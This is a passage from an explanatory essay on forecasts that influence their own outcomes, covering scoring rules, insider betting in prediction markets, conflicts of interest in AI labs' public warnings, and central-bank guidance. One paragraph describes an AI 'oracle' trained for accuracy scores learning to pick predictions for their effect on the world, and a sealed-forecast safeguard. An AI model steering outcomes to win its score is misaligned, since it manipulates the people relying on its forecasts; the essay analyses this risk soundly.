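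In the lab's example, publishing 61% instead of 60% makes the true chance 60.5%. The half-point error adds 0.000025 to the expected score, but the law's greater certainty subtracts about 0.001, roughly 40 times as much. Near an honest forecast, the penalty for a small error is always tiny, and the gain from moving the outcome is usually larger. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if a smooth reaction function were drawn at random from a broad family, the chance that the best-scoring forecast would be a fixed point between 0% and 100% would be zero. Exceptions, such as a fixed point of exactly 50% under the Brier score, are coincidences.

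They also proved that, for a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance it produces is at most the reaction function's steepest slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If each extra 10 points in the forecast moves the law's chance by no more than 2 points, the slope is at most 0.2. Since a forecast can be at most 50 points from 50%, the error can't exceed 10 points.

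Suppose the honest forecast is 30% and the slope is 0.2. The best-scoring forecast is about 23%, and the true chance is then about 29%. If the slope is 0.4, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, although the law would still have an 18% chance of passing. If the forecast is mildly self-defeating, with a slope of −0.2, the best-scoring forecast is 33%, which lowers the chance to 29%. In each case, the team moves its forecast in whichever direction makes the law less likely to pass, because the law was already more likely to fail.

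Oesterheld and colleagues simulated yes-or-no forecasts in which the true chance of the outcome depended linearly on the published forecast, with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5, where they reached 25 percentage points. At that slope, a forecaster whose honest answer was barely above 50% would do best by publishing 100%, and the true chance would then be about 75%. The worst errors shrank at steeper slopes because forecasts with more influence on the outcome come closer to being self-fulfilling.

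They then simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random reaction functions, of which 948 produced results in time. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is about the distance produced by putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Half the errors were below 0.076. The size of the error correlated only moderately (0.31) with how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome, and depended more on the position of the fixed point. The simulations show that substantial errors are easy to produce, but they don't give the error a lab should expect, because the random functions weren't based on how any real public reacts.

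### Changing the scoring rule

If the lab knows a limit on the reaction function's slope, it can use a different proper scoring rule to make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as it likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved this with a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast probability, so accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. They note that nobody could realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. They also proved that every rule with such a small guaranteed error has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

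The rule doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between several correct forecasts either. It always favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it would push the newspaper in the bank-run example toward one of them.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function up to a given steepness. When the influence is weak, the best achievable limit on the error shrinks no faster than the influence does. The lab would face this problem if it replaced its yes-or-no question with one whose possible outcomes were a licensing law, a weaker disclosure law and no law.

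*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose forecast changes the chance of a yes-or-no event, and a user who can audit the expert and penalize dishonesty. Even with audits, strictly proper scoring rules don't make honest reporting the best policy, except in the special case of 50%. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. These rules therefore aren't strictly proper, so they don't guarantee that a forecaster with no influence does best only by being honest. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Chan's results also depend on the forecast affecting the event's probability in particular ways, and the lab doesn't know how its own forecasts affect the outcome.

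### Paying for good outcomes as well as accuracy

Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied forecasters who can influence an outcome after forecasting it. Their example is an in-house market on whether a product will launch on time, which could reward an employee for betting against the launch and then sabotaging it. They looked for scoring rules that reward honest forecasts without rewarding harmful acts. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) calls these rules "principal-aligned," where the principal is the person or organization paying for the forecast.

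A simple version adds a bonus that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, so an honest forecast still earns the most on average. Suppose the lab wants to avoid a licensing law. It pays the team $10,000 × (1 − score), plus another $10,000 if the law doesn't pass. The team receives at least $10,000 if the law fails and at most $10,000 if it passes, so it can never gain by helping the law pass. The scheme could double the lab's costs, and everyone who could affect the outcome would need a bonus.

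But this scheme pays forecasters to fight the law. It prevents only interference that the lab dislikes, and a safety campaigner who wanted licensing would offer the opposite bonus. The approach suits outcomes that almost everyone wants, such as a release without a serious accident. It also assumes that forecasters influence the outcome only through their actions, not through the figure they publish. If the figure did affect the outcome, the bonus would give the team another reason to distort it.

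Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij proved that conditional forecasts may not solve the problem. Even if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome, ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward correct answers, because forecasters are scored only on the condition that comes about and can influence which one that is.

Given the team's earlier estimates of 35% after an on-schedule release and 15% after a delay, an honest forecaster expects scores of about 0.23 and 0.13 respectively, and so would prefer a delay. If executives want to avoid the law, the forecaster can get them to delay by telling them that a release would mean an 80% chance of the law passing, and because they delay, that forecast is never tested.

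Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij offer two solutions. One is to give the forecaster a share of the decision-maker's payoff, plus a small, capped accuracy bonus. Suppose releasing on schedule is worth $1 million more to the executives than waiting, even after they allow for the greater risk of a law. If the forecasters receive 1% of the payoff, steering the lab toward a delay would cost them $10,000. An accuracy bonus of at most $5,000 couldn't make up for that, but it would still reward them for getting the chance right for whichever option the executives chose. The conditions would still have to be complete, and the forecasters would share the executives' goals, so outsiders who disagree with those goals would have good reason to object.

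The other solution is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, leaving out the term that rewards certainty. Estimating that gap requires repeated outcomes. If two independent events have the same chance *q* after a forecast of *p*, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 1 or 0 depending on whether each event happens, then (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) equals (*p* − *q*)² on average. In the example at the start of this section, the expected penalty would be zero for an honest forecast of 60% and 0.04 for an exaggerated forecast of 100%. A bank could use this method on thousands of similar loans, but the lab can't use it for a one-off law.

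### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision-maker who asks several forecasters what would happen under each available action, then chooses the action with the best predicted results. The forecasters' scores are zero-sum, so one can gain only what the others lose.

Suppose two equally well-informed forecasters advise the lab's executives, and each is paid according to how much they outscore the other. One honestly reports a 35% chance of the law after a release, and the other claims 80%. If the executives believe the higher figure and delay, both forecasters are scored on their honest forecasts for a delay, so they tie and the exaggerator gains nothing. If the executives release, the exaggerator expects to lose by 0.2. A forecaster also no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally.

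The same cancellation helps when the public reacts to the forecasts. In the 0.3 + 0.5*p* example, suppose an honest forecaster publishes 60%, an exaggerator publishes 100%, and legislators respond to the average of 80%. The law then has a 70% chance of passing. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.22 and the exaggerator's is 0.30, so exaggerating now produces the worse score.

Competition works only if the forecasters don't collude, and collusion would be hard to rule out if they shared an office and an employer. They also need similar information, since a forecaster who knows much more than the other could mislead the executives without being caught. Zero-sum scores remove the incentive to influence the outcome only when the forecasts agree. If they disagree, the forecaster who gave the law a higher chance gains if it passes, and so has a reason to help it pass.

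The same problem arises when the forecaster is an AI. Some researchers have proposed building an "oracle," an AI that answers questions and makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an oracle trained to get the best score could learn to choose predictions for their effect on the world. Much of the earlier work tried to prevent this by having the oracle predict a world that its answer can't affect. For example, the lab could occasionally seal a forecast at random before anyone reads it, and score only the sealed ones. Since nobody reads the forecasts that are scored, the forecaster does best by reporting the law's chance of passing if nobody sees the figure. That would give the lab an honest private estimate, but not the figure that would stay correct after publication. The method also requires that the forecaster can't influence the law except through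 the forecast, which is reasonable to assume of some AI systems but not of a lab that employs lobbyists.

### Lab employees who bet on their employer

Prediction markets score forecasts with money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues found that in a model of such a market, the price settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. Traders who can change the outcome themselves don't meet that condition.

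Suppose a lobbyist at the lab spends $70,000 on 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the licensing law fails. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the lobbyist would break even on average. If the lobbyist then lowers that chance to 5%, the contracts are worth $95,000 on average, for an expected profit of $25,000. That money comes from other traders, and the market price may look like a good forecast because someone with an inside position bet against the law before it failed.

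Employees of AI companies have more direct control over other events, such as when a model comes out. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, but a spokesperson said its policies prohibit using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora. A lucky outsider or someone who heard a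 rumor could have made the same trades, so the pattern doesn't prove that an employee placed the bets.

In a larger case, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he used an internal data tool to bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon," risking about $2.75 million and making about $1.2 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025. The charges remain allegations. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) identifies the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. The law firm advises companies to check whether their trading and confidentiality policies cover prediction markets.

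*Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the bets were on search trends. Prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of knowing the results early, not of changing them. An employee who bets on a model's release date may be able to both learn the date early and change it. Someone who has bet that a model won't come out by Friday could report one more bug on Thursday to delay the release, and colleagues might never suspect a motive.

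In a similar case outside AI, the exchange Kalshi found in early 2026 that a video editor at the YouTube star MrBeast's company had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him (Fortune, 2026). Kalshi said he probably had access to confidential information. An editor can also change what appears in a video, although Kalshi's accusation didn't depend on his having done so.

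### The rules on trading

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the registered exchanges. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) summarizes an advisory that the CFTC's enforcement division issued on February 25, 2026. According to the advisory, trading can break exchange rules or federal law if the trader has direct or indirect influence over the event, or uses confidential information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. Both conditions could apply to the invented lab's lobbyist. The influence condition matters most for a lab, because it could also cover an employee who has no confidential information but can still affect the result.

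CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice published in March, reports that exchanges listed an average of about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025. Exchanges may list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation. Most of the underlying events fall under a legal category that also requires them to be "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. Most traders can't control a release date, but the executive who sets it can. In the notice, the CFTC asked the public how regulators should treat events that one person or a small group controls, but didn't propose an answer.

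An exchange has to know who its traders are to enforce any such rule. The CFTC later proposed that exchanges collect the employer and occupation of people trading ordinary event contracts, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reported on November 30 that the final rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting system that starts on January 29, 2027. Identity data would help an exchange notice that the winners of a bet on a model's release all work for its developer, but it wouldn't reveal an employee who told a friend the release date.

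### What a ban costs in information

Banning insiders from trading can make prices less informative. According to Gizmodo, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, arguing that they add a "signal." In its notice, the CFTC acknowledges that prices may indicate an event's probability more reliably if informed people trade, and asks whether this benefit could justify allowing it.

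Suppose a market gives the lab a 75% chance of releasing its model by March 1, but a safety researcher knows that the tests have gone badly and a delay is almost certain. If the researcher's bets pushed the market's estimate down to 20%, customers, rivals and legislators would learn about the delay before the lab announced it. If the researcher is banned from betting, the estimate stays wrong until the announcement. A ban does the most harm when the lab would prefer never to publish the information. Even without a ban, though, the falling estimate would reveal only that somebody expected a delay, and legislators deciding whether to regulate would also want to know about the failed tests.

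The benefit is often smaller than it looks. In the Google case, the company published the search results soon after the alleged trades, and it's hard to see what the public would have gained from a slightly more accurate price in the meantime. Other traders paid for that accuracy. People who expect to lose to insiders may trade less or stop, and prices then reflect less of what they know. A ban on insider trading could therefore make prices either more or less accurate.

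The case for letting insiders trade is weakest when they control the event. If a price is accurate because a trader delayed a release to win a bet, the public learns nothing useful about the release from it, and everyone else has to wait longer. For the licensing law, the lab can get most of the benefit without the bets by paying its lobbyists and safety staff a flat fee for confidential forecasts. They would put in less effort without a chance of profit, but they would have no financial reason to make their forecasts come true.

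A ban should also cover trading by the lab itself. Legislators and journalists may read a market price as an independent forecast, so a lab that wanted the licensing law to look hopeless could bet against it and push the price down. The CFTC notice raises a similar concern about people who trade in a prediction market to influence another market. In a market with few traders, the lab might move the price a lot for less than it spends on lobbying, and if the lower price discouraged the law's supporters, the lab could even make a profit.

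## Allowing for the forecaster's interests

A lab that bans its staff from betting on the licensing law still has a large financial stake in what people believe about the law. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026, about a week after investors had valued it at a reported $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A forecast that raised that valuation by 1% would make shareholders almost $10 billion richer, far more than any accuracy bonus could pay.

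Readers can allow for these interests by listing what the lab stands to gain or lose and asking whether each item gives the lab a reason to forecast high or low. The entries in the table are judgments about the invented lab.

| Stake | Reason to publish a high chance of a licensing law | Reason to publish a low chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share price | A license may keep smaller rivals out of the market | Investors may fear delays and legal costs |
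| Customers | A model that needs a license sounds powerful | Businesses may avoid a product that the government could restrict |
| Regulation | Legislators may negotiate with a lab that treats the law as likely | Supporters may give up on a law that looks hopeless |
| Recruitment | Safety researchers may prefer a lab that expects oversight | Engineers may prefer a lab that expects to release freely |
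| Reputation | The lab looks responsible and can later say it gave warning | The lab avoids looking alarmist |

Each of the lab's interests could push its forecast up or down, so knowing that the lab has interests doesn't tell readers whether its 30% is too high or too low. They have to judge which interest matters most at the time. A lab that is about to sell shares probably worries most about investors, while a lab far ahead of its rivals may welcome a license that they can't afford. Interests also differ within the lab. Its lobbyists may get a bigger budget if the law looks likely, whatever the shareholders prefer.

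Public warnings about AI's dangers involve the same conflict. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, but the warning may encourage legislators to ban the product.

### The dispute over AI companies' warnings

In June 2026, critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of issuing self-serving warnings about AI. Within about two weeks, both companies had called for an international way to slow AI development and filed for stock market listings, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, as saying the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing." David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors.

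*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies want to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives similarly talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

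Sacks and Kayser-Bril could both be right if the companies want some laws and not others. A lab might welcome a license that only large companies could obtain and oppose anti-discrimination rules that applied to its current products. But neither critic shows that the warnings had the effect the companies supposedly wanted. Von der Leyen may have had other reasons for weakening the AI Act.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. The Star reports that each company was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, so a warning published on a random day would have a 33% to 50% chance of coming within the two weeks before that company's next release. Stock market listings are much rarer, which makes the overlap with them harder to dismiss. But OpenAI had been calling for an international AI authority since 2023, so the listings can't explain why it began giving warnings,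 though they might explain why the warnings intensified in June.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the critics' explanations "clearly false" and notes that experts outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People can therefore reach such a view without a financial stake in an AI company, but the companies' own forecasts may still be biased, because people who profit from a common belief may hold it too strongly. Alexander also claims that people at the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but supports this with prominent examples rather than a comparison of both groups' answers to the same question.

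Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he warned that competition between developers could lead them to neglect safety. These records are strong evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell shares. But someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and still choose to publicize it when doing so helps their business.

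Alexander also says that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb." Warnings of extinction seem a risky way to sell software, since they give legislators a reason to ban it. But companies sometimes take risks, and one might accept tighter regulation if it expected its rivals to suffer more.

Warnings are better evidence of sincerity when the speaker has something to lose by giving them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. By contrast, in June Anthropic proposed a pause that would apply only if no competitor took advantage of it. Few people expected that condition to be met soon, so Anthropic had little to lose by proposing it. The critics have interests as well. Yann LeCun, who has made arguments similar to Sacks's, runs a $3 billion AI company that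 new regulation could hurt.

Alexander's evidence is good enough to reject the claim that company leaders made up the danger, but their interests could still influence the dates and probabilities they give.

### Insincerity, selection and motivated reasoning

A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can be wrong without lying. If the lab's team believed the licensing law had a 50% chance and published 30% to calm investors, the forecast would be insincere. But the lab may have hired people who already thought regulation was unlikely, which is a selection effect. Or its staff may have started with ordinary views and become less worried about regulation after receiving shares, because they examined unwelcome evidence more critically. This is motivated reasoning, and people who do it believe they are following the evidence.

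Amodei's statements from 2013 are evidence that he is sincere, but a selection effect would produce such statements, because people who expected powerful AI early were more likely than others to start companies that build it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found signs of selection. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" often leave academia to join these companies. More skeptical participants said the companies had a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

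The academics also faced pressures. One said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot." A company researcher thought that discussing it in a university could cost a group its funding. A difference between insiders and outsiders could therefore come from bias on either side, or from better information, since company researchers see new models first. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so Field and colleagues can't say how common any of these explanations is.

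Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the same people's forecasts in different circumstances. Insincere forecasters should give different figures in public and in a confidential survey. Researchers could test for selection by looking at what people believed before they joined the lab, and for motivated reasoning by looking at how their views changed after they received shares. Confidentiality would help only against insincerity, so an executive who wants a less biased forecast would also have to ask people with different backgrounds and no shares.

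### Measured bias in other fields

Many government forecasts serve the government's own interests. An optimistic budget forecast, for example, lets a government put off spending cuts and tax increases. Frankel's (2011) *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes.

| How far ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance | Average overestimate of economic growth |
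| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Some of this may be bad luck, since the global recession of 2008–09 surprised private forecasters too. But bad luck would have affected official and private forecasts alike, and Frankel cites a study of Japan which found that official growth forecasts were too high by 0.7 percentage points and significantly less accurate than private ones.

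The bias was worse in countries that used the euro, whose rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro governments with deficits above the limit kept predicting that their deficits would soon fall below it. These governments could appear to comply by changing the forecast instead of the budget. Canada's government underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing a new target of a balanced budget. Chile, which protects its official forecasters from political pressure, showed no optimistic bias.

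Stock analysts offer a cleaner comparison, because analysts with and without a conflict of interest often judge similar companies. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter manages the sale, and the bank's analysts may then advise investors on whether to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991, and 214 recommendations to buy their shares. Over the next year, shares recommended by the underwriter's analysts did 5.3% worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, while those recommended by other analysts did 13.1% better.

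Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for why the underwriters' analysts did worse, because 12 of 14 brokerage firms did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients. Pressure from the bank is more plausible. One Morgan Stanley memo described a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients." Selection may also have contributed, because a company can choose a bank whose analyst already likes the company.

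Spindler (2006) argues in *Conflict or Credibility* that research by analysts with conflicts of interest could still help investors. A company risks legal liability when it makes optimistic statements about itself, and a favorable analyst could convey good inside information that it couldn't safely publish. That may have happened in some cases, but the average investor who followed the underwriters' advice in Michaely and Womack's sample would have done badly.

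Bent Flyvbjerg has found that planners of large construction projects tend to underestimate costs, and has argued that some do so deliberately to win approval. He recommends using the record of similar projects to correct a new estimate, a method called reference class forecasting.

Google's internal prediction markets most closely resemble the lab's situation, because employees bet on results they could influence. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyzed these bets, which employees made in an artificial currency they could exchange for tickets in a prize draw. In markets with two possible outcomes, the one that was better for Google traded at an average price implying a 46% chance, but it happened only about 20% of the time.

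Employees' optimism appeared only in markets on matters they largely controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found almost no bias at Koch Industries, where employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections. This suggests that a lab's forecasts of its own release dates deserve more suspicion than its forecasts of politics. Forecasts about a licensing law are harder to classify because the lab lobbies over it.

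Google employees working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They may have been trying to impress management. But optimism rose by 3 to 4 percentage points when Google's share price rose by 2%, which looks more like a change in mood than a strategy. New employees were especially optimistic, perhaps because they mistook goals for forecasts, although Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the study in 2007, as traders gained experience and unsuccessful ones dropped out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all contributed.

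### Comparing lab employees with outsiders

Surveys have found little difference between the AI forecasts of industry employees and those of other experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the groups' forecasts, though the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies.

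For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed several groups between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 38 forecasters with excellent records, 27 AI industry employees and 25 AI policy researchers. They grouped the employees and policy researchers as "AI experts." The median forecast for annual US economic growth by 2030 was about 2.5% in every group. When participants assumed very rapid AI progress, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% a year by 2050, compared with 3.5% for the median economist. Forecasts varied more within groups than between them.

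Combining the groups could have hidden a difference between the employees and the policy researchers. Very few of the experts contacted took part, and those who did may not have been typical of their employers. They also answered as individuals in a research survey, so they had less reason to please investors than a chief executive giving a speech. The results are better evidence about what ordinary employees believe than about what companies publish.

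The gap between company leaders' forecasts and everyone else's is harder to measure, because the two groups rarely forecast the same event. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. It also cites outside experts and forecasters who, in August 2025, gave an 8% to 20% chance that a measure of growth in AI computing would triple by 2029. The difference between these forecasts does not measure Clark's bias, because they are about different events and Clark had nine more months of evidence.

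Even when leaders and outsiders answer identical questions, the outsiders could be the ones who are wrong. A gap between their forecasts would be good evidence that the leaders were exaggerating only if events repeatedly fell short of what the leaders had predicted.

### Correcting a forecast from past errors

Readers can correct an interested party's forecast by the average error of similar forecasts. When the governments in Frankel's sample forecast their budget balance three years ahead, they overestimated it by 1.5% of GDP on average. If one of them predicts a deficit of 1% of GDP in three years, a reader should expect a deficit of about 2.5%.

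Subtracting a fixed amount from a probability could give a figure below zero, so a reader can adjust the odds instead. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Good outcomes at Google traded at 46%, or odds of 0.46/0.54 = 0.85. They happened about 20% of the time, or odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the true odds were about 0.29 times the stated odds.

Suppose the invented lab publishes an estimate of a 75% chance that it will release its model on schedule. The forecast concerns the lab's own deadline, and Google's employees were too optimistic about deadlines of that kind. The stated odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3. Multiplying them by 0.29 gives 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88/1.88, or 47%.

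This also lowers the forecast for the licensing law. The team gave the law a 35% chance after an on-schedule release and a 15% chance after a delay. With a 47% chance of an on-schedule release, the overall chance is 0.47 × 35% + 0.53 × 15%, or about 24% instead of 30%. The reader accepts the team's beliefs about the legislature and corrects only the team's optimism about its own deadline.

### When the correction fails

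The Google figures may be a poor guide to the lab. They come from bets made between 2005 and 2007, and the bias faded during that time, so a reader who applied the full correction to an experienced team's forecasts would probably overcorrect.

The lab's own record would be more relevant but may be too short. Suppose the team gave ten earlier releases a 75% chance of being on time, and only five were. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time. The lab's true on-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so cutting the next forecast from 75% to 50% would be rash. A cautious reader could add ten imaginary releases to the record and count 7.5 of them as on time, to match the team's 75% forecast. The corrected forecast would be 12.5/20, or about 63%. The choice to add ten is a judgment, though it matters less as real releases accumulate.

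There is no track record for a country's first licensing law, so a reader would have to use one from another kind of forecast, and the choice could determine the corrected forecast. Koch's record on outside events would leave the 30% almost unchanged. If the lab could largely control the outcome through lobbying, Google's record on employees' own projects would justify a large correction. The reader would also have to decide which outcome the lab wants. If it wants the law to fail, Google's factor raises the chance of the law from 30% to about 59%. If it wants the law to pass because a license would keep out rivals, the same factor lowers the chance to about 11%.

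Past errors can also result from a forecast's influence on the outcome. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe a Google executive telling staff that the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior manager, and that traders in its internal market had expected this. Management changed its plans and met the goal that quarter. If traders had again bet heavily against success, their error would have looked like pessimism, even if their earlier bets had prompted management to act. Bonuses for accuracy can also distort the record when forecasters can influence the outcome.

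A forecaster who expects the correction can cancel it out. If the lab believes it has a 75% chance of releasing on schedule, and knows that readers will multiply the odds by 0.29, it has to publish 91% for them to believe 75%. If it published 75%, they would believe 47%. The correction therefore makes readers underestimate an honest lab's chances, which gives the lab a reason to exaggerate. If readers notice and correct more heavily, the lab has to exaggerate more, until it publishes nearly 100% for almost every release and readers learn very little from its forecasts.

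Investors in Michaely and Womack's sample seem to have corrected too little for analysts' conflicts of interest. In the three days around a recommendation to buy, share prices rose by 2.7% if the recommendation came from the underwriter's analyst and by 4.4% if it came from another analyst. This 1.7-point difference could be chance, but it suggests investors discounted the conflicted advice somewhat. It was much smaller than the 18-point gap in returns over the following year.

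A forecast that stays true once published is also harder to find when readers correct for the forecaster's interests. If legislators read the lab's 34% as 25%, they will react as they would to a trusted forecast of 25%. To find a forecast that stays true, the team would need to know how much legislators distrust the team, as well as how they respond to a number they believe.

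## Deciding what to publish: lessons from central banks

The lab's executives still have to decide whether to publish the licensing forecast, and in what form. Central banks have faced a similar decision for about 30 years. They forecast interest rates that they set themselves, people act on those forecasts at once, and economists have measured the results.

A central bank controls a short-term interest rate, the policy rate. Forward guidance is what the bank tells the public about where it will set that rate. Guidance can change the cost of borrowing before the bank does anything else, because the interest on a three-year loan depends roughly on the average policy rate that lenders expect over that period. If the policy rate is 0% and lenders expect it to stay there for two years and then rise to 3% for the third, they will charge about 1% for a three-year loan. If the bank convinces them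 that the rate will stay at 0% in the third year too, they will charge about 0%, and households and firms can borrow more cheaply that day.

The bank also forecasts inflation, which it influences but doesn't set. Similarly, the lab decides its own release date, as the bank decides the policy rate, but it can only influence the legislature's vote on a licensing law.

### Predictions and promises

*Communication about future policy rates in theory and practice* (Moessner, Jansen and de Haan, 2015) uses a distinction between Delphic and Odyssean guidance that Campbell and co-authors introduced in 2012. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is only a prediction of what the central bank will do. Odyssean guidance is a promise to do it, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast of his ship so that he could not follow the sirens.

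The difference matters when the bank would later prefer to do something else. Suppose the bank in the example promises three years at 0%, and inflation picks up after two. The promise has already led households and firms to take out cheap loans and spend the money, so the bank would now gain by breaking it. Lenders who foresee this may not believe the promise in the first place.

A lab could face the same temptation. Suppose it promises to hold its model back until September 1 to calm legislators, and the legislature adjourns in June. By July the promise has already had all the effect it could have on the legislators, and the lab would profit from releasing early.

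Moessner and colleagues found that central banks generally don't make binding promises when they give forward guidance, although most theories assume they do. Their list of guidance from eight central banks up to March 2015 contains no such promises, which are known as Odyssean guidance. In *Forward Guidance and Expectation Formation*, Sutherland searched 30 years of records for evidence of what policymakers intended, and found that four of eight central banks had made a commitment at least once by 2020. The later end date may explain some of the difference. For example, New Zealand's central bank committed in March 2020 to holding its rate at 0.25% for at least a year.

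Central banks avoid promises because conditions change. A firm statement moves expectations more than a careful one, but if the bank has to abandon it, the bank loses credibility and people may pay less attention to its next statement.

### Published forecasts of the policy rate

New Zealand's central bank has published forecasts of its own policy rate since June 1997, Norway's since November 2005 and Sweden's since February 2007. These forecasts are Delphic, meaning that the banks revise them as the economy changes and don't promise to follow them.

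A central bank has to assume something about interest rates to forecast inflation, which gives it a practical reason to forecast its own rate. Moessner and colleagues discuss three possible assumptions. The bank can assume that its rate won't change, but it often expects to change it. It can use the rate that financial markets expect, but this is circular because markets are guessing what the bank will do. Or it can use its own best forecast of what it will do, which many economists prefer. Similarly, the lab has to assume something about its own release date to make its forecast.

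The US Federal Reserve publishes a chart called the dot plot, in which up to 19 unnamed officials each mark where they expect the policy rate to be at the end of each of the next few years. In Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz point out that a dot doesn't show the reason for the forecast. An official who forecasts a high rate may expect high inflation, or may expect the same inflation as the other officials and want to respond to it more forcefully.

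### How much guidance changes expectations

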